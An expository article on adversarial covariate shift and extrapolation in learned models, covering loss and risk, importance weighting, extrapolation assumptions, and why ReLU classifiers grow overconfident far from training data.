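# Adversarial covariate shift: where learned regression and classification models are most fragile

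## Covariates, learned models and the ways test data can change

A predictive model learns from examples with known outcomes, then predicts outcomes for new inputs. Its predictions tend to be unreliable where training examples were sparse. *Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In *adversarial covariate shift*, an adversary chooses the change to raise the error of one particular model. The adversary may be a real opponent, such as a spammer who rewords messages to get past a filter, but more often it is a mathematical device for finding where a model is most fragile.

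### Loss, risk and the best possible model

A covariate is an input variable that a model uses to predict an outcome y. The word can also mean the whole list of inputs, written as a vector x. In a model of lung-cancer risk, the covariates might be cigarettes per day and years of smoking, and the outcome might be a diagnosis within five years. The task is called regression if y is a number and classification if y is a category. A model is a function f that turns x into a prediction. A linear model multiplies each covariate by a weight and adds the results, so f(x) = ⟨x, θ⟩, where θ is the vector of weights.

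A loss function measures how badly a prediction misses the actual outcome. Regression usually relies on squared loss, (f(x) − y)². In classification with outcomes 0 and 1, the obvious choice is 0–1 loss, which is 1 for the wrong class and 0 for the right one. Because 0–1 loss jumps between two values, it has no slope for a learning algorithm to follow, so practitioners mostly train on logistic loss instead. The model produces a score f(x), and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that score into a probability that y = 1. The loss is then log(1 + e^f(x)) − y·f(x), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. A score of 4 means a probability of about 98%, so the loss is 0.02 if y is 1 and about 4 if y is 0. Logistic loss is therefore much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones, whereas 0–1 loss is 1 for both.

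A model's risk is its expected loss. Liang (2024), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, writes it as two nested averages. The inner one fixes an input x and averages the loss over the outcomes that the true relation produces there. The outer one averages the result over the distribution of inputs, μ. Covariate shift changes μ but not the inner averages, so it can raise a model's risk only by moving more of the inputs to where the inner average was already high.

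The Bayes-optimal model minimizes the inner average at every x. For squared loss, it predicts the mean outcome at x; for logistic loss, the score whose sigmoid equals the true probability; for 0–1 loss, the more likely class. Because the minimization is done separately at each x, it doesn't depend on μ, and the same model stays optimal when the input distribution changes. Its risk can still change. In classification, inputs whose outcome is close to a coin flip are hard for any model, so a shift toward them raises even the lowest achievable risk.

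### When the inputs change and when the relation changes

The statistician Amos Storkey gives an example of covariate shift in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts the risk of lung cancer from past smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes those habits. Heavy smokers become rarer, but a person with a given smoking history has the same risk as before. The other possibility is concept shift, a change in the distribution of y given x. If manufacturers changed the composition of cigarettes so that smoking twenty a day did less harm, the old model would be wrong even if people smoked exactly as before. Liang compares learning under concept shift to shooting at a moving target, because the Bayes-optimal model changes.

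Covariate shift causes trouble when a model captures only part of the true relation between the covariates and the target. Storkey observes that other people's smoking habits do not affect the risk of someone whose habits have not changed, so a model that captures the true relation needs no adjustment. But a curve fitted to light smokers may follow their risk closely and be badly off for heavy smokers, and nobody notices until heavy smokers make up more of the test data.

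The study of covariate shift under that name began with Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira was concerned with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed covariates follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. For models too simple to express the truth, the paper weights each observation by how much more common its covariates are in the population than in the sample. With a correctly specified model and enough data, ordinary unweighted fitting is already optimal. Versions of these weights are still in use, and Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recover them as one case of a broader scheme. They also let the relation between x and y change by a bounded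 amount, and note that test inputs without outcomes cannot confirm that the bound holds. Such inputs cannot confirm the assumption of pure covariate shift either. Theory has developed more slowly than methods, and Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, still describe guarantees for algorithms in this area as sparse.

### Fresh outcomes and carried labels

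Adversarial covariate shift is easily confused with the adversarial example, a better-known phenomenon in which a slight change to a single input makes a model err. In the standard illustration, a classifier assigns a photograph to the wrong category after imperceptible changes to its pixels. Both involve an adversary who changes inputs, but they differ in what counts as the right answer after the change.

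Under adversarial covariate shift, the outcome at the new input x′ is drawn anew from the true relation at x′. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually keep the label of the original input x instead. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, formalize this convention by giving the adversary a finite penalty for moving the covariates and an infinite one for changing the label. The convention exists mainly because labels for perturbed inputs are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, so nobody can measure error against them.

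Keeping the original label for a perturbed image does little harm when the change is imperceptible, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Larger changes can make that label wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3, after which people read it as a 5. Classifiers trained to resist perturbations still labelled it a 3. Scoring against the original label counts that answer as correct, even though the image now shows a 5, and would count a classifier that switched to 5 as wrong.

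Tramèr and colleagues measured how far the two standards can diverge. They took a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any perturbation that changed each pixel by at most 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Within that limit, they made images meant to change what a person would see. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images produced by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. People had changed their own reading on 37% and 88% of these images respectively, so nearly all of the disagreement seems to come from the classifier keeping the original label when the correct label had changed. The guarantee was still correct, because it covered only agreement with the original labels.

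Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that the choice of standard matters even in a very simple problem. Inputs are random strings of bits, and both the truth and the model are rules of the form "positive if all the bits on this list are 1". Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the model's list has 100. By their formulas, an adversary must flip about 50 bits on average to change the model's answer, so the model looks very robust. But it takes at most 6 flips to produce an error against the true rule. On a typical input, around half of the model's 100 bits are 0, so the model answers "negative" and still does after the adversary turns on the few bits that make the true answer "positive". Diochnos and colleagues argue for judging x′ by the truth at x′, partly because a model identical to the truth then has zero adversarial risk, whereas it can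 look fragile under the other conventions.

That last oddity also affects training. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, fitted a small neural network to 60,000 examples with one covariate, letting the adversary move each input by up to 1. When the moved inputs carried their original outcomes, the network's probabilities converged to values that were too smooth and differed from the true ones. When the target was instead the true distribution at the moved input, the probabilities came out nearly right. Pang and colleagues could use this second target only because they had specified the true relation themselves, which is unknown for real data. They also proved that, when a proper distance measures error, the errors under the two targets differ by at most the largest change in the true outcome distribution within the adversary's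 reach, averaged over inputs. The carried outcome is therefore a good stand-in where the true distribution barely changes nearby, but the bound gives no such assurance where it changes a lot.

Moving inputs while keeping their labels is formally concept shift, because it creates pairs (x′, y) that the true relation would not in general have produced, and so changes the distribution of y given x. Liang similarly points out that in work on adversarial examples that lets the inputs within each class shift, the Bayes-optimal model shifts too. Holding the relation fixed means that any model can be measured against the same correct answer, however far the adversary shifts the inputs.

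### An example with two covariates

A linear problem that can be solved by hand shows most of what can go wrong. Inputs have two covariates, (x1, x2), and the true parameter is θ* = (1, 1), so the outcome has mean x1 + x2 and noise variance 1. During training only x1 varies, and x2 is always 0. For example, x2 could be how far a laboratory's temperature is from its usual setting, if nobody changed the thermostat while collecting the data.

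Take any parameter of the form θ = (1, c). On a training input it predicts

1·x1 + c·0 = x1,

whatever c is. All of these models make identical predictions on the training data, so they have identical losses there, whether squared, logistic or 0–1. A million more measurements in the same room would not separate them. Away from the training data they part company quickly: at the input (1, 3), c = 1 gives a prediction of 4, c = 0 gives 1, and c = −1 gives −2. The data fix the first weight (given enough of them to average out the noise) and are silent on the second.

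A learning algorithm still has to return some value of c. A common choice is the smallest-norm fit, which is the shortest weight vector among those that fit equally well. The length of (1, c) is √(1 + c²), which is smallest at c = 0, so the learned parameter is θ0 = (1, 0). Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of fitting, reaches this solution from zero weights even if nobody asks for it explicitly, because each step adds multiples of training inputs to θ, and those inputs all have 0 in second place, so the second weight stays at 0. Liang describes the general case, with possibly infinitely many covariates, where the smallest-norm fit is the projection of θ* onto the space that the training inputs span. This projection keeps the part of θ* that the training data can determine and sets the rest to zero.

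The vector θ* − θ0 is the error direction, here (0, 1). For squared loss it determines the expected loss at any input:

⟨x, θ* − θ0⟩² + 1 = x2² + 1.

The 1 is noise that no model can predict. On the training data, where x2 = 0, θ0 has the lowest possible loss, as it would on a new test set from the same room. At (1, 3), however, its expected loss is 10.

The two ways of judging an adversary's move also give different results in this example. Suppose the adversary moves the input from (1, 0), where the mean outcome and the model's prediction are both 1, to (1, 3). The prediction is still 1, so the error against the carried outcome is unchanged, as it would be however far x2 moved. But the mean outcome at the new input is 4. Judged against carried outcomes, θ0 would therefore appear perfectly robust to changes in x2, the only direction in which it is wrong.

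In the classification version, y equals 1 with probability σ(x1 + x2), but the learned model predicts σ(x1). At (1, −3), the model puts the probability that y equals 1 at 73%, when the true probability is 12%. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a simpler example of the same problem. Its classifiers split the plane by a line through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test inputs include another opposite pair, v and −v. The labels of u and −u give no information about the labels of v and −v.

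The example does not show where an adversary would move the inputs. The answer may depend on whether the adversary is trying to raise the squared loss or the logistic loss, since the two respond differently to changes in the inputs, so the natural guess of moving along x2 may not always be right. The example also does not explain why a model fails in the region the adversary picks, or what changes if the model trains against perturbed inputs from the start.

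## What extrapolation is and why error grows there

A model extrapolates when it predicts at an input for which its training data provide little information. Statisticians define this precisely in several ways, and a prediction can count as extrapolation under one definition but not another.

### Four definitions and the cases that separate them

The simplest definition counts an input as extrapolation if it lies outside the support of the training distribution. Under this definition, no value of a normally distributed covariate would ever qualify, because the support of a normal distribution is the whole real line, yet a sample of a thousand will almost certainly contain nothing beyond six standard deviations. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) therefore also describes a definition relative to the sample, under which a model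 extrapolates wherever training points are few or absent, even inside the support.

Another definition counts an input as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions, the hull's edge is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Any input inside the hull is a weighted average of training inputs.

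The last definition relies on leverage, a quantity from linear regression. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs, the leverage of an input x is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

When the linear model is correct and the noise has variance σ², the fitted prediction at x has variance σ²h(x) over repeated samples. A common rule of thumb is that x counts as extrapolation if its leverage h(x) is higher than that of every training input.

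These definitions can give different results when there is a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose the training values of one covariate are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 and their negatives, and the model has to predict at 0. If the training distribution produces nothing between −1 and 1, then 0 is outside the support and far from any data, but inside the hull. Its leverage depends on the model. For a straight line, leverage is lowest at 0, where it is 0.1. A parabola could curve up or down in the gap, and its leverage at 0 is 0.60, higher than the maximum of 0.50 at the training inputs.

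When covariates are correlated, a point can be far from the data even if each covariate is within its usual range. Suppose height and weight are measured in standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of 0.95. A person two standard deviations above average in height and two below in weight would pass a check of each covariate separately, but the combination is extremely rare. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean after allowing for correlation, is (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²) for a point (a, b) and correlation ρ. It is 160 for this person, against about 4 for somebody two standard deviations above average on both. Leverage increases with this distance, and the point also has low density and lies outside the convex hull of any ordinary sample. If the distribution is normal, only the support definition would not class the point as extrapolation,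 because a normal density is positive everywhere.

Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, use the Mahalanobis distance as a one-sided test of whether a prediction task has moved away from the training data. A large distance is a warning, but a small one doesn't establish that the input is among the training data. For example, the center of the hole has a distance of 0.

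In high dimensions, the hull is no longer useful for identifying extrapolation. With 100 independent standard normal covariates and 10,000 training inputs, a new input from the same distribution lies about 10 standard deviations from the center, because its squared distance is a sum of 100 squares that average 1. When projected onto the line from the center through the new input, the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The largest of 10,000 such values is usually near 4, so the hull ends less than halfway to the new input. By the hull definition, nearly every test input is extrapolation, even though the distribution has not shifted. Counting close neighbors leads to the same conclusion, since the nearest training input is typically about 11 units away. But the average leverage of a new input is only about 100/10,000, or 0.01, so a correctly specified linear model predicts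 there almost as well as any model could.

Whether data are too sparse therefore depends on the model. For a given model, the *extrapolation region* consists of the inputs outside the training support, plus those inside it where the training data are too sparse to determine the prediction.

### Unidentified directions, variance and the wrong model form

Predictions go wrong in the extrapolation region for three separate reasons, and collecting more data of the same kind cures only one of them.

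One source of error is that the data may not identify a direction at all. In the two-covariate example, the data did not determine the second weight, so the learned model ignores x2 although the true outcome depends on it. This is *unlearned signal*, variation in the true outcome along a direction to which the model does not respond. The same model also makes the opposite error. If the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, −3), the true mean stays at 0 but the prediction rises to 3. This is *spurious response*, variation in the prediction along a direction in which the true outcome does not vary. With squared loss, a given change in x2 increases the loss by the same amount in both cases.

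Kasahara and colleagues found something close to unlearned signal in models of ships' fuel consumption. They trained machine-learning models on the annual fuel reports of bulk carriers and container ships in European waters, including 2,443 ship-years for the bulk carriers. The models predicted total fuel use on held-out data within a few percent. But when the researchers changed every ship's speed by the same percentage, the predictions for bulk carriers hardly moved, although in engineering theory engine power rises with the cube of speed. In a cost–benefit analysis, slowing the bulk carriers by 5% or 10% makes money if fuel use responds as the theory predicts and loses money if it responds as the models predict. This isn't a clean case of extrapolation, because speed varied in the training data and extrapolation explained only a modest part of the flat response. The engineering benchmark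 is also a formula, not a measurement of what the same ships burn at other speeds.

Variance is the error that comes from having a finite, noisy sample. Suppose 11 training inputs are evenly spaced on [−1, 1] and the truth really is a straight line. The fitted line is the average outcome plus a slope times x. The average has variance σ²/11, and the slope has variance σ²/4.4, where 4.4 is the sum of the squared inputs. The two are uncorrelated because the inputs are centered on 0, so the variance of the prediction is

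σ²(1/11 + x²/4.4).

This variance is 0.09σ² at x = 0, 0.32σ² at x = 1 and 2.14σ² at x = 3, about 23 times its value at the center. A small error in the slope has little effect on predictions near the middle of the data, but the effect grows in proportion to the distance from the middle. With a hundred times as many observations at the same 11 places, these variances would be a hundred times smaller.

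If a covariate varies slightly instead of staying constant, the data identify its weight, but the estimate has high variance. In the two-covariate example, suppose the laboratory's temperature varied independently of x1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 measurements, noise variance 1 and an x1 of standard deviation 1, the prediction would have variance 0.001 at (1, 0) and 0.9 at (1, 3). Predicting as well at (1, 3) as 1,000 measurements allow at (1, 0) would take roughly 900,000 measurements.

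More data does not help when the model has the wrong form. A straight line fitted to y = x² on the same 11 points, without noise, has slope 0 by symmetry, and its intercept is the average of x², which is 0.4. The line is off by 0.6 at x = 1 and by 8.6 at x = 3. Its mean squared error on the training inputs is 0.125, which moderate noise would easily hide. At x = 3 its squared error is 74, nearly 600 times as much.

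### Reweighting the training data

Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, addresses the wrong-form error. It generalizes Shimodaira's weights for surveys and multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the training inputs and q is the density of the test inputs. Averaging the weighted loss over p gives the same result as averaging the plain loss over q, because p cancels.

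Suppose the test inputs for the parabola are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, in equal proportions. The three training points at these inputs then get a weight of 11/3 each, and the other eight get 0. The weighted line has slope 1.6 and misses the parabola by at most 0.03 on the test inputs, compared with up to 0.6 for the unweighted line. But the weighted fit depends on three observations instead of eleven, which raises the variance of its prediction at x = 1 from 0.32σ² to 0.83σ².

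The *effective sample size* puts a number on this loss:

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size is 3 in the example, and n when all weights are equal. In large samples it is close to n divided by the average of w² over the training distribution. If the ratio never exceeds L, that average is at most L, so the effective sample size is at least about n/L.

The effective sample size falls quickly as the test inputs move away from the training inputs. If both are normal with variance 1 and their means are a distance μ apart, the average squared importance weight is e^(μ²), and the effective sample size is divided by that amount. A shift of one standard deviation divides it by 2.7, a shift of two by 55 and a shift of three by about 8,100.

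An unbounded density ratio can be manageable if its large values are rare enough. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training inputs uniform on [0, 1] and test inputs with density −log x. The ratio goes to infinity as x approaches 0, but so slowly that its average square over the training distribution is only 2, which makes the effective sample size half the actual one.

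In practice nobody knows the ratio, and estimating it adds another source of error. A popular method fits the ratio by least squares, but *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes that its objective varies greatly from sample to sample when the candidate ratios have no bound. Liu and colleagues get around this by first estimating a relative ratio, which compares the test density with a mixture of the training and test densities. This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the share of test inputs in the mixture. They then cut off the largest estimates and convert the result back into the ordinary ratio. They prove that regression with the estimated weights learns at nearly the best possible rate, provided the true ratio has finite moments and there are enough unlabelled inputs. If the relative ratio is only as smooth as the theory minimally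 requires, the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow as the square of the number of labelled ones, so that (constants aside) a thousand labelled examples require a million unlabelled ones. The work includes no experiments.

*TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) avoids estimating the ratio. The method fits a sum of two functions, f + b, to the labelled training data while penalizing the size of b at unlabelled test inputs with strength λ. It then discards b and predicts with f. The function b can absorb whatever is peculiar to the training region, so f can fit the part that matters for the test inputs. With unlimited data, the method minimizes the squared error of f over the test distribution, with each input weighted by p/(p + λq), which always lies between 0 and 1.

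Their experiments show that ordinary weighting can perform badly even with the exact ratio. In one, they fitted a cubic polynomial to 320 labelled examples from a more complicated curve, moving the training distribution away from a fixed test distribution in 21 steps. At the largest shift, the ratio is ((1 − x)/x)³, which is 1 at x = 0.5 and 729 at x = 0.1, and the average squared weight is infinite. Exact weighting got worse as the shift grew, and TILT had the lowest error at every step, averaged over 100 trials.

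Another experiment had 4,096 covariates, 1,024 labelled examples and a deliberately weak network of 16 hidden units. The means of the training and test inputs were up to 3 units apart. By the formula for normal distributions, a shift of 3 leaves an effective sample size of 1,024/8,100, or about an eighth of one observation, so a handful of examples carries nearly all the weight. Exact weighting deteriorated rapidly, as expected. TILT was the most stable method, but Yamamoto and Wainwright tuned all the methods on 128 labelled examples from the test distribution, which a user facing real covariate shift may not have.

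They also built a case where the best achievable rate is known. A share 1/L of the training inputs was spread evenly over [0, 1], like the test inputs. The rest were all at 0, where every candidate function equals 0, so only about n/L of the n observations are informative. The lowest achievable error therefore shrinks as (n/L)^(−4/5). TILT's error shrank at that rate, with its settings chosen using knowledge of the truth, while the error of unweighted fitting scaled as L·n^(−4/5). At L = 100, the shift multiplies the error by about 40 for TILT and by 100 for unweighted fitting.

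Weighting helps little when the model is flexible enough. In a control experiment with 16 covariates, where the same small network could represent the truth well, unweighted fitting stayed competitive with weighted fitting over much of the range of shifts. This result is expected from Shimodaira's analysis of correctly specified models.

None of these methods helps where training and test inputs do not overlap. If p(x) is 0 and q(x) is not, the ratio is undefined, and no reweighting of points in [−1, 1] can show what a curve does at 3. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about reweighting methods generally. TILT remains well defined without overlap, but its weight p/(p + λq) is 0 wherever p is 0, so errors there do not count toward the quantity TILT minimizes. In the two-covariate example, this excludes errors at every test input with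 a nonzero x2.

### Extrapolating from measurement towers

Real shifts seldom change only the inputs. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) assembled hourly data from 207 towers, mostly in Europe and North America, that measure the exchange of carbon and water between land and air. The practical goal is to predict these exchanges where there are no towers, using 13 covariates such as air temperature, radiation and satellite measures of vegetation. They defined three test scenarios: later years at the same sites, 40 randomly chosen new sites, and the 40 warmest sites after training on the cooler ones.

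To measure covariate shift, Fries and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Higher accuracy indicates a larger shift, and the classifier was least accurate when the test data came from later years, more accurate for random new sites, and most accurate for the warmest sites. To measure conditional shift (their name for concept shift), they fitted a model to the training data, reweighted the test inputs to resemble the training inputs, and recorded how much the error still rose. The table gives these increases and the median error of the best of seven standard methods across test sites (site-years in the first scenario).

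| Scenario, from least to most covariate shift | Median error, evapotranspiration | Median error, plant carbon uptake | Conditional shift, evapotranspiration | Conditional shift, plant carbon uptake | Conditional shift, net carbon exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later years, same sites | 3.9 | 2.3 | 14.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| Random new sites | 4.7 | 3.2 | 7.5% | 16.6% | 9.2% |
| Warmest sites | 5.6 | 3.0 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

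Evapotranspiration errors are in hundredths of a millimeter of water per hour, and carbon-uptake errors in micromoles of CO₂ per square meter per second.

For evapotranspiration, the loss of water from plants and soil, error is higher in scenarios with more covariate shift. Part of this increase is unrelated to the models, because evapotranspiration varies more at the warmest sites. Even a constant prediction has a median error of 9.3 in the first scenario and 11 in the last. The best method's error rises from 42% to 51% of the constant prediction's error. For carbon uptake, the absolute error is slightly lower at the warmest sites than at random new ones, despite the larger covariate shift.

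The scenarios rank differently by conditional shift than by covariate shift. Conditional shift is smallest at random new sites for evapotranspiration and at the warmest sites for carbon uptake. Its likely causes are drivers that no satellite records, such as soil properties, which can change the relation between the measured covariates and the outcome. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. When Fries and colleagues repeated the comparison on a distribution concentrated where training and test inputs overlap, the carbon-uptake figure for the warmest sites rose from 2.4% to 8.0%. They had also wanted to reweight training inputs to resemble the test inputs, but those weights were "large and unstable". The measure covers only the region of overlap, so it can't be used to tell how the relation changed at inputs unlike any in training.

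Training for bad cases did not reliably help either. One of the seven methods, Group DRO, minimizes the loss on whichever group of training data has the highest loss. At the warmest sites, the 90th percentile of its weekly evapotranspiration errors was 7.3, compared with 4.0 for an ordinary network of the same design.

### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

Without data in a region, any guarantee about predictions there has to come from an assumption. A function can match every training outcome exactly and take any value at all elsewhere. Theoretical work on extrapolation therefore consists largely of finding assumptions that are weak enough to believe and strong enough to be useful. (Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs have to give something else up, such as an answer at every input.)

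Smoothness is the most familiar assumption used to extrapolate. Engelke and colleagues describe a method by Pfister and Bühlmann, which assumes that derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the support than inside it, and derives upper and lower limits for the curve there. These limits can depend heavily on the order chosen. For example, the slope of x² lies between −2 and 2 on [−1, 1]. If it stayed in that range, the value at x = 3 would be between −3 and 5, but it is really 9. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, and assuming that it stays at 2 gives exactly 9, but data from [−1, 1] fit both assumptions equally well.

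A different assumption is that noise is added to the covariate before the function acts, rather than to the outcome as in most regression models. In this pre-additive model, y = f(x + ε), so some outcomes observed at the edge of the training range come from f evaluated slightly beyond it, and their spread carries information about the shape of f there. Shen and Meinshausen, whose work Engelke and colleagues also review, proved that for a single covariate this information is enough to identify f outside the support.

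Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, assumes that the far tail follows a simple pattern already visible in the largest observations. For example, after a suitable transformation of x and y, the median of y is often close to a linear function of x when x is large. In classification, a similar assumption implies that the best classifier for very large inputs depends only on their direction from the origin, so a learner can fit it to the few largest training examples and apply it farther out. The theory covers extreme inputs that are rare draws from the training distribution, so it does not cover an adversary who sends inputs in a direction that this distribution never produces.

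Kong and colleagues rely on causal structure instead. They assume that two kinds of hidden variables generate an image. The first kind determines the label and stays within its training range. The second kind, such as background or camera angle, may leave its training range but does not affect the label. If the second kind alters only a limited set of pixels, a learner can in principle recover the label however extreme the change, as with a cow photographed on the moon. If it may alter every pixel, recovery requires a moderate shift and well-separated classes. These results depend mainly on the assumption that variables that leave their training range do not affect the label. That assumption fails in the two-covariate example, where x2 leaves its range and the outcome depends on it.

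The strongest assumption is a known function class. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) studies the largest factor by which mean squared error can grow from the training region to a new region when the difference between truth and model belongs to a given class. This factor is infinite if the class is unrestricted. If the class is built from finitely many fixed features, such as polynomials up to some degree, the factor can be computed from the inputs alone, before anyone measures an outcome in the new region.

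For straight lines on the 11 training points, the factor that limits the error ratio at a new input x is 11·h(x) = 1 + 2.5x², which is 23.5 at x = 3. For parabolas, it is 616 at the same input. The factor grows as the square of the distance for lines and as the fourth power for parabolas. The line fitted to y = x² had an error ratio of nearly 600, far above the limit for lines. Its error is a parabola, so the limit for parabolas applies, and the ratio is just within it. A limit computed for too small a class of functions can therefore be badly wrong, while one for a larger class may be too loose to use.

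Wei and colleagues tested the approach on five physical systems whose behavior changes at a critical point, such as a magnet that loses its magnetization as it warms. They trained on one side of the critical point and predicted the other. The true function belonged exactly to the assumed class in only one system, but the computed bound held in all five. Error also tended to grow as a power of the distance between the training data and the critical point. In four of the systems, polynomial regression had a mean squared error of between 0.1% and 5% of the outcome's variance, compared with 11% to 32% for a standard neural network that had fitted the training side almost perfectly. The exception was a layer of fluid heated from below, where the network predicted temperature best. Its predictions flattened out beyond the training data, where the true temperature profile also happened not to change.

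## What neural networks predict far from their training data

In Wei and colleagues' fluid experiment, the network's predictions flattened out beyond its training data. Other networks' predictions continue along a slope, and some classifiers assign almost all probability to one class. Two well-known findings seem to conflict. A proof shows that a common type of classifier assigns nearly all probability to one class as its input moves outward, but in a set of experiments, predictions drifted toward an uninformative average.

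### Why ReLU classifiers become certain

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear function to each number. A popular choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With two classes, the probability of each class is the sigmoid of its score minus the other class's score. The classifier's confidence is its highest probability.

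Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input x, a ReLU classifier's confidence at αx approaches 100% as the scaling factor α grows.

1. Each ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with its value unchanged. As long as no unit switches, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many on–off patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides.
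2. As α grows, αx travels outward along a ray. A straight line crosses a convex region in one unbroken stretch, so the ray can't leave a region and come back to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is αs_k + c_k, where s_k is its slope along the ray and c_k is a constant. Let class m have the steepest slope. Its lead over class k is α(s_m − s_k) + c_m − c_k, which grows without limit, so its probability approaches 1.

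The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope. This happens in a negligible share of directions, unless two classes have identical weights throughout a region. For example, if the two scores in the last region are 0.5α − 5 and 0.3α + 5, the classifier gives each class a probability of 50% at α = 50. At α = 100, the scores differ by 10 and the confidence is 99.995%.

All of this holds whichever class is correct. The learned classifier in the two-covariate example, with score x1, is the simplest case because a single linear region covers the whole plane. Its predicted probability that y equals 1 is already far too high at (1, −3). At (5, −15), five times as far from the origin, it reaches 99.3%, while the true probability is about 0.005%.

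Dividing all scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther from the data. The effect depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units are active only near stored training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

To measure how far an input must be from the training data, the researchers scaled up images of random noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 8.1 for one trained on small color photographs (CIFAR-10), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range, and the theorem does not cover inputs confined to that range. But when the researchers clipped the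 values back into range, the ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

### Drift toward the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to approach the *optimal constant solution*. This is the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss when a model ignores its input. For squared loss, it is the mean training outcome. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so for ten equally common classes it is 10% each.

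Like Fries and colleagues, they measured unfamiliarity by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Their score is the classifier's average estimate of the probability that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Across eight datasets, higher scores were associated with network predictions closer to the optimal constant. The shifts included sketches of objects that the network knew from photographs, skin images from other countries, and product reviews by new users. The pattern held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks.

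The score measures how easily a classifier can separate two datasets, which isn't always the same as how hard the new inputs are. A test set containing only one kind of training image would score high even if the network had trained on thousands like it. To make the shift larger for the product reviews, Kang and colleagues also kept only new reviews that the network had misclassified. This probably favored low-confidence predictions, so the review data are weaker evidence than the rest.

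One explanation is that a trained network's weights shrink the signal from unfamiliar inputs. Each layer receives a set of numbers, called features, from the layer before. Its weight matrix mainly preserves the few directions that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them, and the losses compound from layer to layer. If each of five layers passed on 60% of the usual signal, only 8% would be left at the end. As the signal shrinks, the biases, which don't depend on the input, come to dominate the output.

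This explains why the output becomes constant, but not why the constant is a good guess. When Kang and colleagues set the signal entering a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the optimal constant. They partly explained this with a proof for a simplified network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a single bias in the last layer. That bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training points nearest the decision boundary. If those points have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, the bias approximates the optimal constant.

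The drift can make a system abstain more often without explicit instruction to do so. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each answer about an image: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards approached these values and the system abstained more often.

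### How both findings can hold

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether predictions diverge far from the training data depends on the type of network and input. It limits the claim of divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network. Softmax probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, normalization keeps internal values bounded, and the output for a distant high-dimensional input may depend on little except the network's biases.

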